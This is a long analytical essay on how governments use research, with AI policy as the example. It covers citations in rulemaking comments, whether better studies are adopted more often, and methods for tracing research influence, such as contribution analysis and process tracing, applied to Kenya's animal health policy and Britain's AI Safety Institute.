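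Tran and colleagues also checked whether the cited research had been peer reviewed when the commenter used it. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints, which are papers posted publicly before peer review. The proportion varied from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but the differences disappeared once the researchers allowed for the length of comments and the habits of individual organisations. By the time of the study, 401 of the 921 distinct preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more probably will, because many of the rest were recent.

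Businesses seemed to rely on preprints most when they cited themselves. Of their 117 self-citations to research, 75 (64.1%) were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The paper presents this only as a lead for further work, and the numbers are small.

Heavy use of preprints is understandable in a field where a paper can be out of date before a journal publishes it, but it means policy documents often cite work before anyone has checked it. For example, official bodies cited a preprint on AI and productivity that has since been withdrawn.

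The study is less convincing when it sorts commenters by their motives. It borrows the term "honest broker", meaning an expert who widens a decision-maker's options, and applies it to civil society groups because they cited every type of source at a high rate. But a campaign group can cite a court ruling, a news story and three studies that all support the same policy. As Tran and colleagues acknowledge, the data do not record which policies the comments supported.

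### Comments that agencies cite and reject

Alexander Love, in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the rule's binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly comments from well-resourced groups.

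The law gives agencies a reason to mention the comments they receive. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, explains that an agency issuing a rule must respond to significant comments. Love argues that agencies therefore mention comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while remaining free to decide as they like. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, is consistent with this. It found that agencies gave their most detailed answers to comments about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response to them. Agencies were much more willing to clarify wording, and overall they made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised.

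Love's two-thirds only approximates the share of citations without influence. A comment that defends a draft rule against its critics has succeeded if the agency leaves the text unchanged, and a change that follows a comment may have had another cause.

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help agencies handle comments, used a language model to classify 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment with a provision that the agency had changed or added between the draft and the final rule. In 13.8% of the pairs, the final rule took specific phrasing from the comment, and in another 15.8% it addressed the commenter's concern in the agency's own words. In 35.0% the comment and the provision merely shared a topic, and in 35.4% the agency had rejected the suggestion. So even where the text had changed, in about 70% of the pairs there was no sign that the agency had followed that comment. The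 labels are imperfect, since a human checker confirmed only 80% of the cases labeled as borrowed phrasing.

Some evidence also suggests that agencies are selective about what they cite. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments that members of Congress sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2010 and 2022. In its final rules, the SEC responded more to higher-quality comments, and was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to others. However, Kinnard measures responsiveness by citations, so if Love is right, some of the good comments received only a careful reply.

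### Why people cite research

The reasons for citing research in a policy document fall roughly into four groups. The table shows how a regulator might cite the same invented paper, by Okafor, for each of them. The paper recommends a low training-compute threshold so that reporting rules would cover many AI models.

| Reason | What the regulator might write |
|---|---|
| Support | "We have lowered the threshold because Okafor shows that the original one would miss several dangerous models." |
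| Background | "Developers are using more computing power each year (Okafor)." |
| Rebuttal | "Okafor recommends a lower threshold, but overlooks the cost to universities." |
| Legal cover | "We considered the evidence on lower thresholds, including Okafor, and have kept our proposal." |

A database would record four citations, but only the first suggests that the paper's main argument had any effect. The background citation uses a fact that the regulator could have found in many other places. The rebuttal shows that somebody read the paper and rejected its advice, which counts against the paper more than no citation would. The citation for legal cover may show only that a lawyer wanted the name in the document.

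A reader can usually recognise background and rebuttal from the sentence around a citation. Telling real support from symbolic use, which Haunschild and colleagues call "window dressing", is much harder. For example, the first sentence in the table would read the same if the regulator had found Okafor's paper after making the decision.

Haunschild and colleagues cite a survey by Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) on how government respondents use university research. About 40% said the research was at least moderately important for instrumental use, 52% for symbolic use and 60% for conceptual use, which is the kind least likely to result in a citation.

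### A small case of citation drift

Even an accurate citation count can mislead if the people citing a work describe it incorrectly. Repeated citation can gradually change what people think a work found, and there is an example in the research on AI policy citations itself.

Tran and colleagues compare their preprint figure of 41.9% with a result from a 2025 paper by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, and call the two nearly identical. They say that paper shows the citation of preprints "in AI policy documents" rising from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. A reader would conclude that governments and think tanks now cite preprints about as often as commenters do.

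But the study seems to have been about academic papers. For an earlier version, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for records containing the words "AI" and "policy". They say they did not focus on official policy documents or government publications. Their rate for Europe rose from 4.84% in 2015 to 38.43% in 2024, and their American rate from 2.78% to 37.78%. These figures are so close to those Tran and colleagues quote that the later version almost certainly used the same kind of data. The search may also have included papers that weren't about AI policy, because "policy" in machine learning also means the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

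The two percentages also measure different things, so it is a coincidence that both are about 40%. Suh and colleagues measured the share of papers that cited at least one arXiv preprint, whereas Tran and colleagues measured the share of research citations that were to preprints. An article with 60 research references, one of them to a preprint, counts fully towards the first figure, but preprints make up less than 2% of its research citations.

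The slip is easy to make, since "AI policy research" and "AI policy documents" differ by a single word, and it does not affect Tran and colleagues' own results. But a database would count their reference to Suh and Byrne like any other, and a regulator who relied on their sentence would be misled about what governments cite.

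## Whether better research is used more

To estimate how much more likely decision-makers are to use good research than poor research, someone has to score the quality of a set of studies without looking at their uptake, then find out which ones decision-makers used. No one seems to have done this for AI strategy research. The closest evidence comes from studies of mental health agencies, local government, development research and academic publishing. Their findings differ, partly because the researchers meant different things by quality.

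### How officials judge research when someone asks them

For *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas showed 155 decision-makers in American mental health agencies summaries of real research reports, 50 in all, and asked them to rate the reports' characteristics and usefulness. The answers suggested that officials apply two tests. The truth test is whether they can rely on a report, which they judge by the quality of the research and by how well the findings fit what they already know and expect. The utility test is whether the report gives them direction, either by pointing to a feasible action or by challenging current practice.

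In the study, officials rated a report as more useful when they thought the research was better, which gives some support to using adoption as a proxy for quality. They also gave credit to reports that challenged current policy, so they weren't only looking for confirmation of it. But a correct report with surprising findings starts at a disadvantage in the truth test. The officials also didn't have to act on what they read, and the same person judged both a report's quality and its usefulness. Someone who likes a report will tend to rate it highly on both.

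*Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research* (Weiss and Weiss, 1981) compared the views of 155 decision-makers, apparently the same ones, with those of 100 social scientists. The two groups judged research in much the same ways, although the social scientists had expected them to differ. This partly supports the premise that decision-makers can recognise good advice, but it is easier to agree on what good research looks like than to find the flaw in a particular study.

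In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues measured research quality by sample size, which does not depend on officials' opinions. They recruited 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The officials could then bid for the results of real trials, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Two of the trials were small (123 children in Michigan and 130 in Jamaica) and two were large (1,420 in Colombia and 4,667 across the United States).

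The officials bid more for the large trials and changed their estimates more after seeing the results. They did not give more weight to the trials from Jamaica and Colombia, although those countries are closer to Brazil in income. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates at all. Rough calculations by Hjort and colleagues suggest that the officials paid less attention to sample size than a fully rational learner would have.

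This is the best evidence that political leaders respond to quality, but the experiment made quality easy to judge. The tablet displayed each trial's sample size next to its location, with little else to distinguish one trial from another, and it recorded changes of mind within minutes. An argument about whether licensing AI developers would slow a race between them has no sample size, so an official would have to judge the reasoning, which the experiment did not test.

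### What local governments adopt

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether telling mayors about research changed policy. From 1,818 mayors at a national convention, they randomly chose about half to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described several trials in which such letters had worked. About 38% of the invited mayors came. The researchers surveyed municipal officials 15 to 24 months later and estimated that attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32% in the control group.

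The experiment shows that research can change what governments do, but not that better research changes more, because every mayor at the presentation heard about the same strong evidence. To test that, the researchers would have needed a second group of mayors to hear an equally confident presentation about a policy with weak evidence behind it. They acknowledge that a recommendation from the same trusted organisation, without the evidence, might have worked as well.

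*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) comes closer to the comparison needed to test the proxy. It covers 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to their letters and emails. A city might send half of the people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and the other half a simpler one, then count how many in each group paid. The researchers asked every city department involved what it had sent out since. Cities had adopted a tested version in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%.

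The table compares adoption rates for different groups of trials. The ratio in the first two rows is a likelihood ratio like those used earlier, where "good" means that the new version worked.

| Trials compared | Adoption rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant improvement / no improvement | 30% / 25% | 1.2 |
| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% / 17% | 2.2 |
| Larger cities / smaller cities | 32% / 22% | 1.5 |
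| Original city staff still there / gone | 33% / 19% | 1.7 |
| City already sent a similar letter / letter was new | 67% / 12% | 5.8 |

About 45% of the trials found a significant improvement, compared with about half of the trials whose results cities adopted. Adoption is therefore a poor indicator of whether a letter had clearly worked, and a much better one of whether the city was already sending something similar. Two of the new letters raised the response by more than 20 percentage points, but the cities stopped using them.

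DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter, somebody is responsible for it and can easily change the wording. If the letter existed only for the trial, nobody has the job of sending it again. Forgetting does not seem to explain it, because 14 of the 15 city contacts who mentioned the results remembered them correctly. City employees said that priority from their leaders would most help them adopt successful letters, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

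Evidence did matter once a city had decided to act. In six trials that tested several new versions, the city adopted one, and in five of those it chose the version that had worked best. Similarly, a regulator might use good research to set a training-compute threshold, even if research had little to do with the decision to have one.

One limit of the study as a test of whether better research is used more is its size. The comparison between the largest and smallest effects rests on about nine adoptions against four, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 6. It is fair to say that evidence does not strongly predict adoption, but the study is too small to show that evidence does not matter.

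The study is also limited because it compares favourable with unfavourable results more than good with poor research. All 73 trials were randomised, and most were large enough to be informative. A careful trial showing that a new letter fails is good research, and a city that drops the letter has used that research properly. The more worrying cases are the roughly four in 16 where no new version had improved on the alternative but the city adopted one anyway.

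People who know the field also expected adoption to follow the evidence more closely than it did. Before publishing, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, more than half of them researchers, to predict the adoption rates. On average they predicted 13% for the smallest effects and 49% for the largest, a much steeper rise than the real one. They expected a pre-existing letter to make a difference of only 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55. If experts overestimate how closely adoption follows evidence, readers who take adoption as a sign of quality probably do too.

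### Rigour and readiness for use

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) has scored a much wider range of research. It used Ofir and colleagues' framework to rate 170 pieces of work from 130 projects it had funded, in fields that included climate adaptation and food policy. Three specialists in each of seven areas looked at citation data, interviewed potential users, and agreed on ratings in discussion. They scored rigour separately from how well the researchers had positioned the work for use.

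IDRC reports a strong positive correlation between rigour and usefulness, though its summary of the results gives no figure. *Making a difference in the real world?* (McLean and Sen, 2019), the formal analysis of the same 170 studies, draws the more modest conclusion that there is no clear trade-off between the two, which would be true even if they were unrelated. Both findings count against the common worry that researchers have to give up rigour to be useful.

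The IDRC (2014) scores tell us less about whether decision-makers choose rigorous work, because the scoring instrument leaves out actual uptake. The same specialists also scored both methods and positioning, so a project that impressed them with its methods may have gained a few points for its positioning. IDRC also admits to a bias, because it used its own tool to judge work it had chosen to fund.

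Better evidence may come from five programme evaluations in which IDRC used Ofir and colleagues' framework in 2026. The evaluations also looked at what the programmes had contributed to outcomes, so if IDRC published the scores for each project, someone could check whether the more rigorous projects had achieved more.

### Whether policy documents cite better papers

Citations allow much larger samples, but quality is harder to measure in a large sample. One source of expert judgement is the Research Excellence Framework, the British government's periodic assessment of university research. Universities submit their best papers and, separately, case studies of research that had effects outside academia. Panels score both, and the scores affect funding.

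Bornmann, Haunschild and Adams (2018), in *Do altmetrics assess societal impact in a comparable way to case studies?*, compared these submissions with mentions of the papers in policy documents, the news and social media. Papers cited in the case studies had more policy mentions than papers submitted as research output. But among the case-study papers alone, mentions had a negative or near-zero correlation with reviewers' scores. On this evidence, policy mentions may help to separate research with some claim to impact from other research, but they cannot rank that research by its impact.

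Even the first result is less independent than it looks, because a university deciding which research to write up may well start by searching for policy documents that cite its staff. The panels also scored how widely and deeply the research had affected society, so a high score does not mean that the research was correct.

Policy documents often cite papers that scientists cite heavily. *Societal and scientific impact of policy research* (Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González, 2024) describes a 2022 study of climate research in which papers with policy citations had many more scientific citations than papers without them. It also describes a study by Yin and colleagues (2021), which found that policy documents on COVID-19 relied heavily on recent, influential, peer-reviewed work.

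But scientific citations are a doubtful measure of quality, and they share some causes with policy citations. A paper on a prominent topic in a famous journal will attract more attention from both scientists and officials, whatever its merits. Dorta-González and colleagues' own analysis of nearly 125,000 articles from 434 policy journals supports this suspicion, since news coverage predicted policy citations better than scientific citations did. News coverage may reflect a finding's importance, but it also reflects how surprising the finding is.

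A more direct test is to assess the papers themselves. According to Dorta-González and colleagues, Abbott and colleagues (2022) did this for early reviews of the evidence on COVID-19 and found that a review's quality did not significantly affect whether policy documents cited it. Few of the reviews had any policy citations, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, governments badly needed reliable summaries on this subject, and reviewers have well-established checklists for judging them.

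*The spread of retracted research into policy literature* (Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel, 2023) examined how policy documents cite retracted papers. Journals retract papers for serious errors or misconduct, so retracted papers should be among the worst in the literature. Policy documents had cited about 2.3% of them, which is similar to some estimates for ordinary papers. Approving citations were about twice as common as critical ones, and many came after the retraction.

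Taken at face value, this suggests a likelihood ratio close to 1, at least for telling retracted papers from the rest. But the comparison is rough, since estimates for ordinary papers range from under 1% to about 4%. Prominent papers also get more scrutiny, so a flawed paper's prominence may lead to both its policy citations and its retraction.

Retraction is also an uneven measure of quality. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found that retraction rates ranged from about 4 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. At the Association for Computing Machinery, a single incident accounted for 98.3% of all retractions. These differences reflect how publishers detect and handle bad papers as well as how many they publish. The citations made after a retraction are harder to excuse, because anyone who checked could have learned of the problem.

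AI strategy research has no real equivalent of this safeguard. Much of it appears as institute reports or preprints, and no journal editor is responsible for withdrawing an institute's report if its central argument turns out to be wrong.

### What carries over to AI strategy

In some respects, the American cities were unusually well placed to act on evidence. The letters were cheap, lawyers had already approved them, and the trials measured their effect on the city's own residents. City staff had helped to design the trials and knew the results. If adoption followed the evidence only loosely there, it would be surprising for it to follow research quality closely in AI strategy, where the advice is more expensive to carry out and cannot be tested in a trial.

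Ministers and chief executives may examine advice on AI more closely than mayors examine advice on reminder letters. The letters are a minor matter for a mayor, and the city employees said they lacked attention from the top, whereas AI now gets plenty of it. But closer examination helps only if there is evidence to find, and a minister comparing two rival plans for licensing AI developers has no results for either, however long she studies them.

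The finding about inertia probably carries over better than any of the numbers. Suppose one paper proposes adding a question to a form that AI companies already file, and another proposes an international inspectorate. A government could adopt the first in a few months and might never adopt the second, even if the second paper were much better. Anyone using uptake to compare papers should therefore compare proposals about equally hard to carry out. DellaVigna and colleagues' reanalysis of Hjort and colleagues' data is consistent with the finding about inertia, since the Brazilian session seems to have been more persuasive in places that already sent tax letters.

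None of this gives a likelihood ratio for AI strategy, mainly because the field has no agreed score for research quality. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present a tool that scores AI policies, rather than research, on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They based the scoring rules on expert feedback and analysis of policy texts, and compared the results with those of commercial language models.

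The title is slightly misleading, because the tool measures how strongly a proposal emphasises each aim. Carvão and colleagues say that the tool does not assess whether a policy would work or is desirable. A bill could score highly on safety by discussing it on every page, even if nothing in the bill would make a model safer.

The paper does not list a comparison with uptake among its contributions, and such a comparison could not show whether better proposals are used more, though it could still be useful. If legislatures favoured bills that emphasise national security, for example, researchers who later studied quality would need to allow for that, or they might mistake a fashionable theme for a good argument.

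The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public expert evaluations of research, comes closer to measuring quality. Its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) lists among its earlier work evaluations of a survey of expert opinion on best practices for AGI safety and governance, and of a long-range forecasting tournament on existential risks. But after more than a year of treating AI as a priority area, it had not settled on a strategy for the area.

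The Unjournal's *Response Synthesis* (2026), which summarises the views of nine team members and advisers, notes that governance research falls outside the quantitative work the organisation is most comfortable judging. The organisation also struggles with speed. In April 2026 the team was still debating whether to evaluate an influential essay on AI training from October 2025, and some thought it was too late. Suggestions included publishing as soon as one evaluator had reported, and paying reviewers to spend an hour on the claim that matters most. One adviser proposed reviewing think tank reports and AI companies' descriptions of their models, which rarely go through peer review.

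The Unjournal does not seem to have compared its ratings with uptake either, and its current collection would be poorly suited to the comparison because it contains few governance papers and evaluators tend to choose work that people are already discussing. Comparing only prominent papers cannot show whether quality helps a paper become prominent.

A proper test would start with a random sample of newly released AI strategy papers. Evaluators would score the reasoning without knowing the authors' names, as far as possible in a small field, and someone else would record uptake a few years later. The sample would have to be large. If decision-makers adopted 20% of good papers and 10% of poor ones, researchers would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At rates of 3% and 1.5%, which are probably more realistic, they would need about 1,500 of each. IDRC guesses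 that its detailed method takes almost twice as much time and money as ordinary peer review, so a first study would probably have to measure a more common kind of uptake, such as briefings given or citations by governments.

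## Tracing how research contributed to a decision

A briefing or a citation shows that a paper reached decision-makers. To find out whether it influenced them, an evaluator has to work out what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Evaluators have developed several methods for reaching a reasonable judgement.

### The attribution problem

Suppose a government orders AI companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a year after a report from an institute recommended the same rule. During that year, two other institutes proposed similar rules, a dangerous chatbot failure stayed in the news for a week, and a large company told ministers that it could accept a reporting duty. The civil servants in charge may have planned the rule before any of this happened. The people involved are also not neutral witnesses, because the institute wants to impress its funders, the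 minister wants to look well advised, and the company wants credit for cooperating.

It is hard to credit a policy to any one of its causes, a difficulty evaluators call the attribution problem. Suppose a government had a 60% chance of adopting a rule without an institute's report and a 70% chance with it. Assuming the report never put anyone off the idea, it made the difference in only 10 of every 70 such adoptions, or one in seven, though the institute could sincerely claim success in all 70.

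Dividing up the credit is harder still. An early post at On Think Tanks asks whether anyone could attribute 10%, 20% or 75% of a policy to a single actor. One difficulty is that shares based on what would have happened without each contribution need not add up to 100%. If the rule depended on both the report and the chatbot failure, removing either would have prevented it, so each share would be 100%. If two institutes had each done enough to persuade the minister, removing only one would have changed nothing, so each share would be zero, even though removing both would have changed the outcome.

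### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluation specialist, developed contribution analysis for cases like this, where there is no control group. It aims only to show that a reasonable person would accept that the research contributed alongside other causes.

The evaluator starts by stating the causal story in enough detail that evidence could show it to be wrong. In the incident example, the story is that a civil servant read the report and summarised it for the minister, the minister approved the idea, and government lawyers drafted the rule from it. The evaluator then lists the assumptions behind each link, such as that the civil servant had not already chosen a deadline, and the rival explanations. An obvious rival explanation is that the lawyers copied the 72-hour figure from European data protection law, which already gives companies that long to tell regulators about a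 breach of personal data.

Next, the evaluator gathers evidence from drafts, emails and interviews, and looks for the weakest links in the story. Perhaps a draft written before the report was published already contains the 72-hour deadline, with a note about data protection law. That draft doesn't define a "serious incident", but the final rule does, in terms that closely resemble the report's. The evaluator would investigate whether the definition came from the report, for example by interviewing the lawyers, and then revise the story. In the revised version, the report did not bring about the rule or its deadline, but it probably supplied the definition. The definition matters because it determines which incidents companies have to report.

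The method works only if the evaluator takes the rival explanations seriously. A causal claim can go unchallenged because nobody asked for the earlier draft, and an evaluator paid by the institute has little reason to ask for it.

### Process tracing

Contribution analysis does not specify how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Process tracing, which political scientists use to explain single events, has two main tests that help with this weighting.

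A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if the story is true. If the report shaped the definition, the lawyers must have had access to the report before they finished writing. If they finished in March and nobody outside the institute saw the report until April, the story is false. Passing the test proves little, because the lawyers had access to many other reports too.

A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely if the research had not contributed to the decision. For instance, the report might have miscopied a number from its source and defined a serious incident as one that affects 1,000 people instead of 10,000. If the government's definition contains the same mistake, the lawyers almost certainly took it from the report. The absence of a shared mistake would mean little, since most borrowing doesn't leave this kind of evidence.

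The likelihood ratio introduced earlier also applies here, with influence in place of quality. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from a 50% chance that the report shaped the definition. The probability in the hoop test is slightly below 100% because records are sometimes incomplete.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the report had influence | Chance of finding it if not | Chance of influence if found | Chance of influence if not found |
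|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers had the report in time | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Rule repeats the report's mistake | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Much of what researchers offer as proof of influence would pass neither test. A typical example is a meeting with the minister's adviser, since advisers meet many people whose advice they ignore. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but three officials who all heard the story from the institute's director provide roughly as much evidence as one.

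### A policy change in Kenya, traced backwards

The Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a British think tank, used a method called the episode study. *Making a difference* (Hovland, 2007) explains that the method starts from a policy change and works backward. Evaluators build a timeline of decisions, documents and people, then ask why each decision happened, checking conflicting accounts against each other. They treat research as one possible cause among several.

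*Animal Health Care in Kenya* (Young, Kajume and Wanyama, 2003) used the method to study why Kenya took more than 15 years to draw up a policy accepting community animal health workers. These are livestock keepers who receive some training and treat their neighbours' animals for a fee. Kenyan law reserved paid veterinary work for registered vets and people they supervised. But the dry regions had more than 75% of the country's livestock and fewer than 10% of its livestock service staff. In 1987 the Intermediate Technology Development Group (ITDG), a British NGO, trained 17 community animal health workers. It intended from the start to test the idea and, if it worked, use the results to change policy.

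The timeline, which drew on a workshop and interviews with 27 people, contains few moments when an official read a report and changed course. Budget cuts left government vets in the dry regions with almost no money for travel, which made them willing to join NGO schemes that everyone knew were, strictly speaking, illegal. The director of veterinary services appointed in 1990 opposed the schemes as a threat to professional standards. His successor, who had worked in the field, ignored requests to rule on whether the schemes were legal, so they spread.

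In January 1998 the Kenya Veterinary Board bought a full-page newspaper advertisement warning that vets who trained the workers could lose their registration. The advertisement backfired, because it forced supporters and opponents to look for a solution together. It also unblocked the proposed Hübl study of livestock services in the dry regions, and that study did much to change official attitudes. The authorities approved standards for the workers in 2001, but the national vets' association resisted the new legislation, which had still not passed when Young and colleagues published their account.

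They conclude that politics influenced the process far more than anything else, and that personal relationships mattered at least as much as formal structures. Formal research contributed "relatively little", and research reports even less, except for the Hübl study. Seeing the schemes at work and hearing from the livestock owners who used them was much more persuasive. One project took Kenyan vets to see a successful vaccination programme in South Sudan. The results impressed the vets, but they doubted that an approach from a country at war would suit Kenya. They became more interested after visiting a similar programme in Ethiopia.

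The importance of research in this case depends on what counts as research. ITDG regarded its schemes as action research, meaning research that tests an idea by putting it into practice. If a working pilot counts, research was central to the change, and only the written reports were marginal.

The authors were also close to the events. Wanyama worked for ITDG, and Kajume was the deputy director of veterinary services and had championed the schemes inside government. Kajume was also one of the three people who carried out the Hübl study, the only report that the authors credit with much influence. They may well be right about its influence, since few people knew the events better, but a sceptical reader would want to see the department's files.

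Research played a larger part in Sphere, a project that set minimum standards for disaster relief. Sphere was the subject of another of ODI's episode studies, several of which BetterEvaluation's *Episode studies* lists. According to a summary in SSWM's *How the Sphere Project Came into Being*, an evaluation of the aid response in Rwanda gave the project more or less immediate impetus. The evaluation was regarded as thorough and highly credible, but its impact was only partial.

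### Tracking forwards from the research

Hovland contrasts episode studies with innovation histories, which start from an innovation and trace its effects. People who worked on the innovation draw up a timeline together, map how the organisations involved dealt with each other, and then interview others to fill the gaps.

This is a good way to learn how an idea spread, but it tends to overstate the idea's importance, because most events in the history are included for their connection with the innovation. A history that began with ITDG's 17 trainees would continue through its annual workshops to the 2001 standards, and might leave out the budget cuts or treat the Veterinary Board's advertisement as an obstacle that ITDG overcame. People are also more likely to write the history of an innovation that caught on than of one that disappeared.

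Working backwards from a policy change also misses some of the influence research has. An evaluator will not come across research that persuaded a government to leave a policy alone, and may miss ideas that officials absorbed so long ago that nobody remembers the source. Carol Weiss thought research often has its effect in this second way.

Outcome mapping, a method from Canada's IDRC, addresses the problem of hindsight by having a research team record the changes it hopes for at the start. The team names its "boundary partners", the people and organisations it works with directly, and writes down how it hopes their behaviour will change. It then keeps journals of what they do. An institute working with an AI company might hope that the safety team will attend a briefing, later ask for comments on a planned test, and eventually publish its results unprompted. Because the institute writes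 this list in advance, it cannot quietly redefine success afterwards. The journals still don't show whether the company would have done the same things without the institute, and users of the method claim only to have contributed.

### What think tanks do in practice

Few think tanks attempt anything this thorough. For the Global Public Policy Institute study *Whose Bright Idea Was That*, Bressan and Hoxtell (2023) interviewed 19 people from 16 think tanks in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. No interviewee claimed that their whole measurement system was useful, and most questioned the value of at least some of their own metrics. Most of the think tanks tracked mainly their resources and output, such as publications and media appearances. Only one had ever hired an outside evaluator, and only once.

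An organisation that works to end violent conflicts had one of the more ambitious systems. Its staff rated each publication or meeting on whether it had given decision-makers new knowledge, changed their opinion or led them to act. The scale is sensible, but the staff were rating their own work, which the organisation acknowledged was a weakness.

One interviewee described researchers who claimed to have influenced a decision because they had been in the room when a policymaker made it. One think tank had held a debate with one of the less popular candidates in a local election, and the candidate won. The think tank's representative accepted that it could not take full credit for the result. Even partial credit would require evidence that the debate changed people's votes.

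Bressan and Hoxtell attribute much of this to a lack of time and money. Funders increasingly ask for proof of impact, but think tanks struggle to find any who will pay for producing it.

Between 2009 and 2019, the funders of the Think Tank Initiative invested over £100 million in think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America, beginning with a group of 52. *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact* (Taylor, 2022) describes the programme's evaluations from the perspective of its former manager. The funders and staff discussed at length whether to estimate how the think tanks would have fared without support. Unsuccessful applicants were a natural comparison group because the programme had chosen the think tanks through an open competition, but it considered studying them unrealistic. It also decided, partly for reasons of feasibility, not to make improvements in people's lives a central question.

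The evaluators of the first phase collected 65 "stories of change" from people involved in the programme. Taylor found them valuable for both evaluation and communication. These purposes can conflict, because the stories that impress a donor are unlikely to be a fair sample of what happened.

In the second phase, another team spent almost four years evaluating how the programme had contributed to changes in the think tanks and their influence. They considered its funding, training and networking together with outside influences, such as political openness and other sources of money, and followed 13 think tanks closely. Some think tanks had been transformed, others had only survived turbulent conditions, and most fell in between. The evaluators also concluded that think tanks were influencing national policy. The evaluation gave a fuller picture than any count of publications could, but it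 had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the think tanks would have done equally well without the programme.

### How far to trust insiders

On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* (2025) argues that evaluators have become too cautious about claiming impact. Its author had advised think tanks for years to speak of contribution rather than attribution, which seemed "a mirage", but changed their mind after interviews about the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research, a body at the World Health Organization. Ministers, researchers and civil society leaders named health policies that the Alliance had strengthened, and many believed the changes would not have happened without it. The paper proposes that evaluators accept such testimony as evidence of impact when it comes from a diverse and well-informed group. Aidan Muller, commenting on a draft, suggested that one credible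 source could sometimes be enough.

Evaluators often have no better evidence than interviews, and the Kenyan study would have been impossible without them. An insider can report who read a document, what people argued about, and when somebody changed their mind. But neither the insiders nor the evaluator saw what would have happened without the Alliance, so insiders can only offer an informed guess about it. Informed guesses can be wrong, as when experts overestimated how closely American cities followed the results of their own trials.

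Some insiders also have reasons to be generous. The author counts among the Alliance's achievements the careers that took off thanks to its grants and connections, and people who owe an organisation their careers tend to think well of it. The author suggests comparing several people's stories, which would be a much better safeguard if the group included people who opposed the policy or whose grant applications failed.

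The earlier post at On Think Tanks was more sceptical, calling clear links between research and policy rare and "often, in my opinion, made up". It blamed a lack of data more than a lack of methods. If that is right, an institute could help future evaluators more by saving dated drafts and meeting notes than by choosing a better framework after the decision.

### Whether AI safety work changed policy

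People who follow AI policy disagree about whether AI safety research changed what governments did or whether they would have acted anyway once ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI. The question is too broad to answer as a whole, so an evaluator would trace a single decision, such as a government's decision to set a compute threshold or create a new public body, or a company's decision to adopt a safety framework.

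In October 2023, for example, the British government announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Its white paper on AI regulation, published that March, had not proposed one. On one account, officials drew on the work of safety researchers, who had spent years developing the idea that advanced models might have dangerous capabilities and should be tested for them. The rival explanations are that ministers reacted to ChatGPT on their own, that the heads of AI companies persuaded the prime minister when they met him in May, or that he wanted a field in which Britain could lead the world. These explanations partly overlap, since some of the company heads had taken an interest in safety research long before then.

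For the account to pass a hoop test, officials must have known of the researchers' ideas before they settled on a testing institute. A smoking gun might be an internal plan that first included model testing the week after a particular briefing and described it in the briefing's words. Only someone with access to the government's files could look for such a plan.

Comparing countries would also help. ChatGPT became available in much of the world at about the same time, so it explains why governments turned to AI in 2023 better than it explains why Britain chose to test for dangerous capabilities instead of concentrating on jobs or copyright. Safety research is therefore a more plausible cause of the content of Britain's policy than of its timing. The complaint mentioned earlier, that AI governance had few if any proposals ready when ChatGPT appeared, is evidence that officials did not simply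 adopt a finished plan. It is consistent with Dafoe's view that the field's main assets were its people and their understanding of the problem.

### Why a complete trace does not establish correctness

Even if the files proved that Britain would not have created its AI Safety Institute without one particular paper, they would not show whether creating it was a good idea. In the incident example, the best evidence that the report influenced the government is that the government copied the report's mistake.

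The Sphere standards are a real case of the same gap. ODI traced them to the Rwanda evaluation, but their standing is still in dispute. Alternatives Humanitaires' *Are humanitarian standards scientific* (2021) disputes advocates' description of Sphere as a scientific revolution, arguing that the archives do not support it. Neither account of the standards' origins can settle whether, say, 15 litres of water a day is enough for each person in a refugee camp, because that takes evidence about people's health in the camps.

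According to a paper from IIED, a British policy research institute, it is nearly impossible to trace a precise path from a piece of research to a policy and its outcome. The paper recommends that evaluators assess the quality and timeliness of the research, its contribution to debate, and its potential rather than actual impact.

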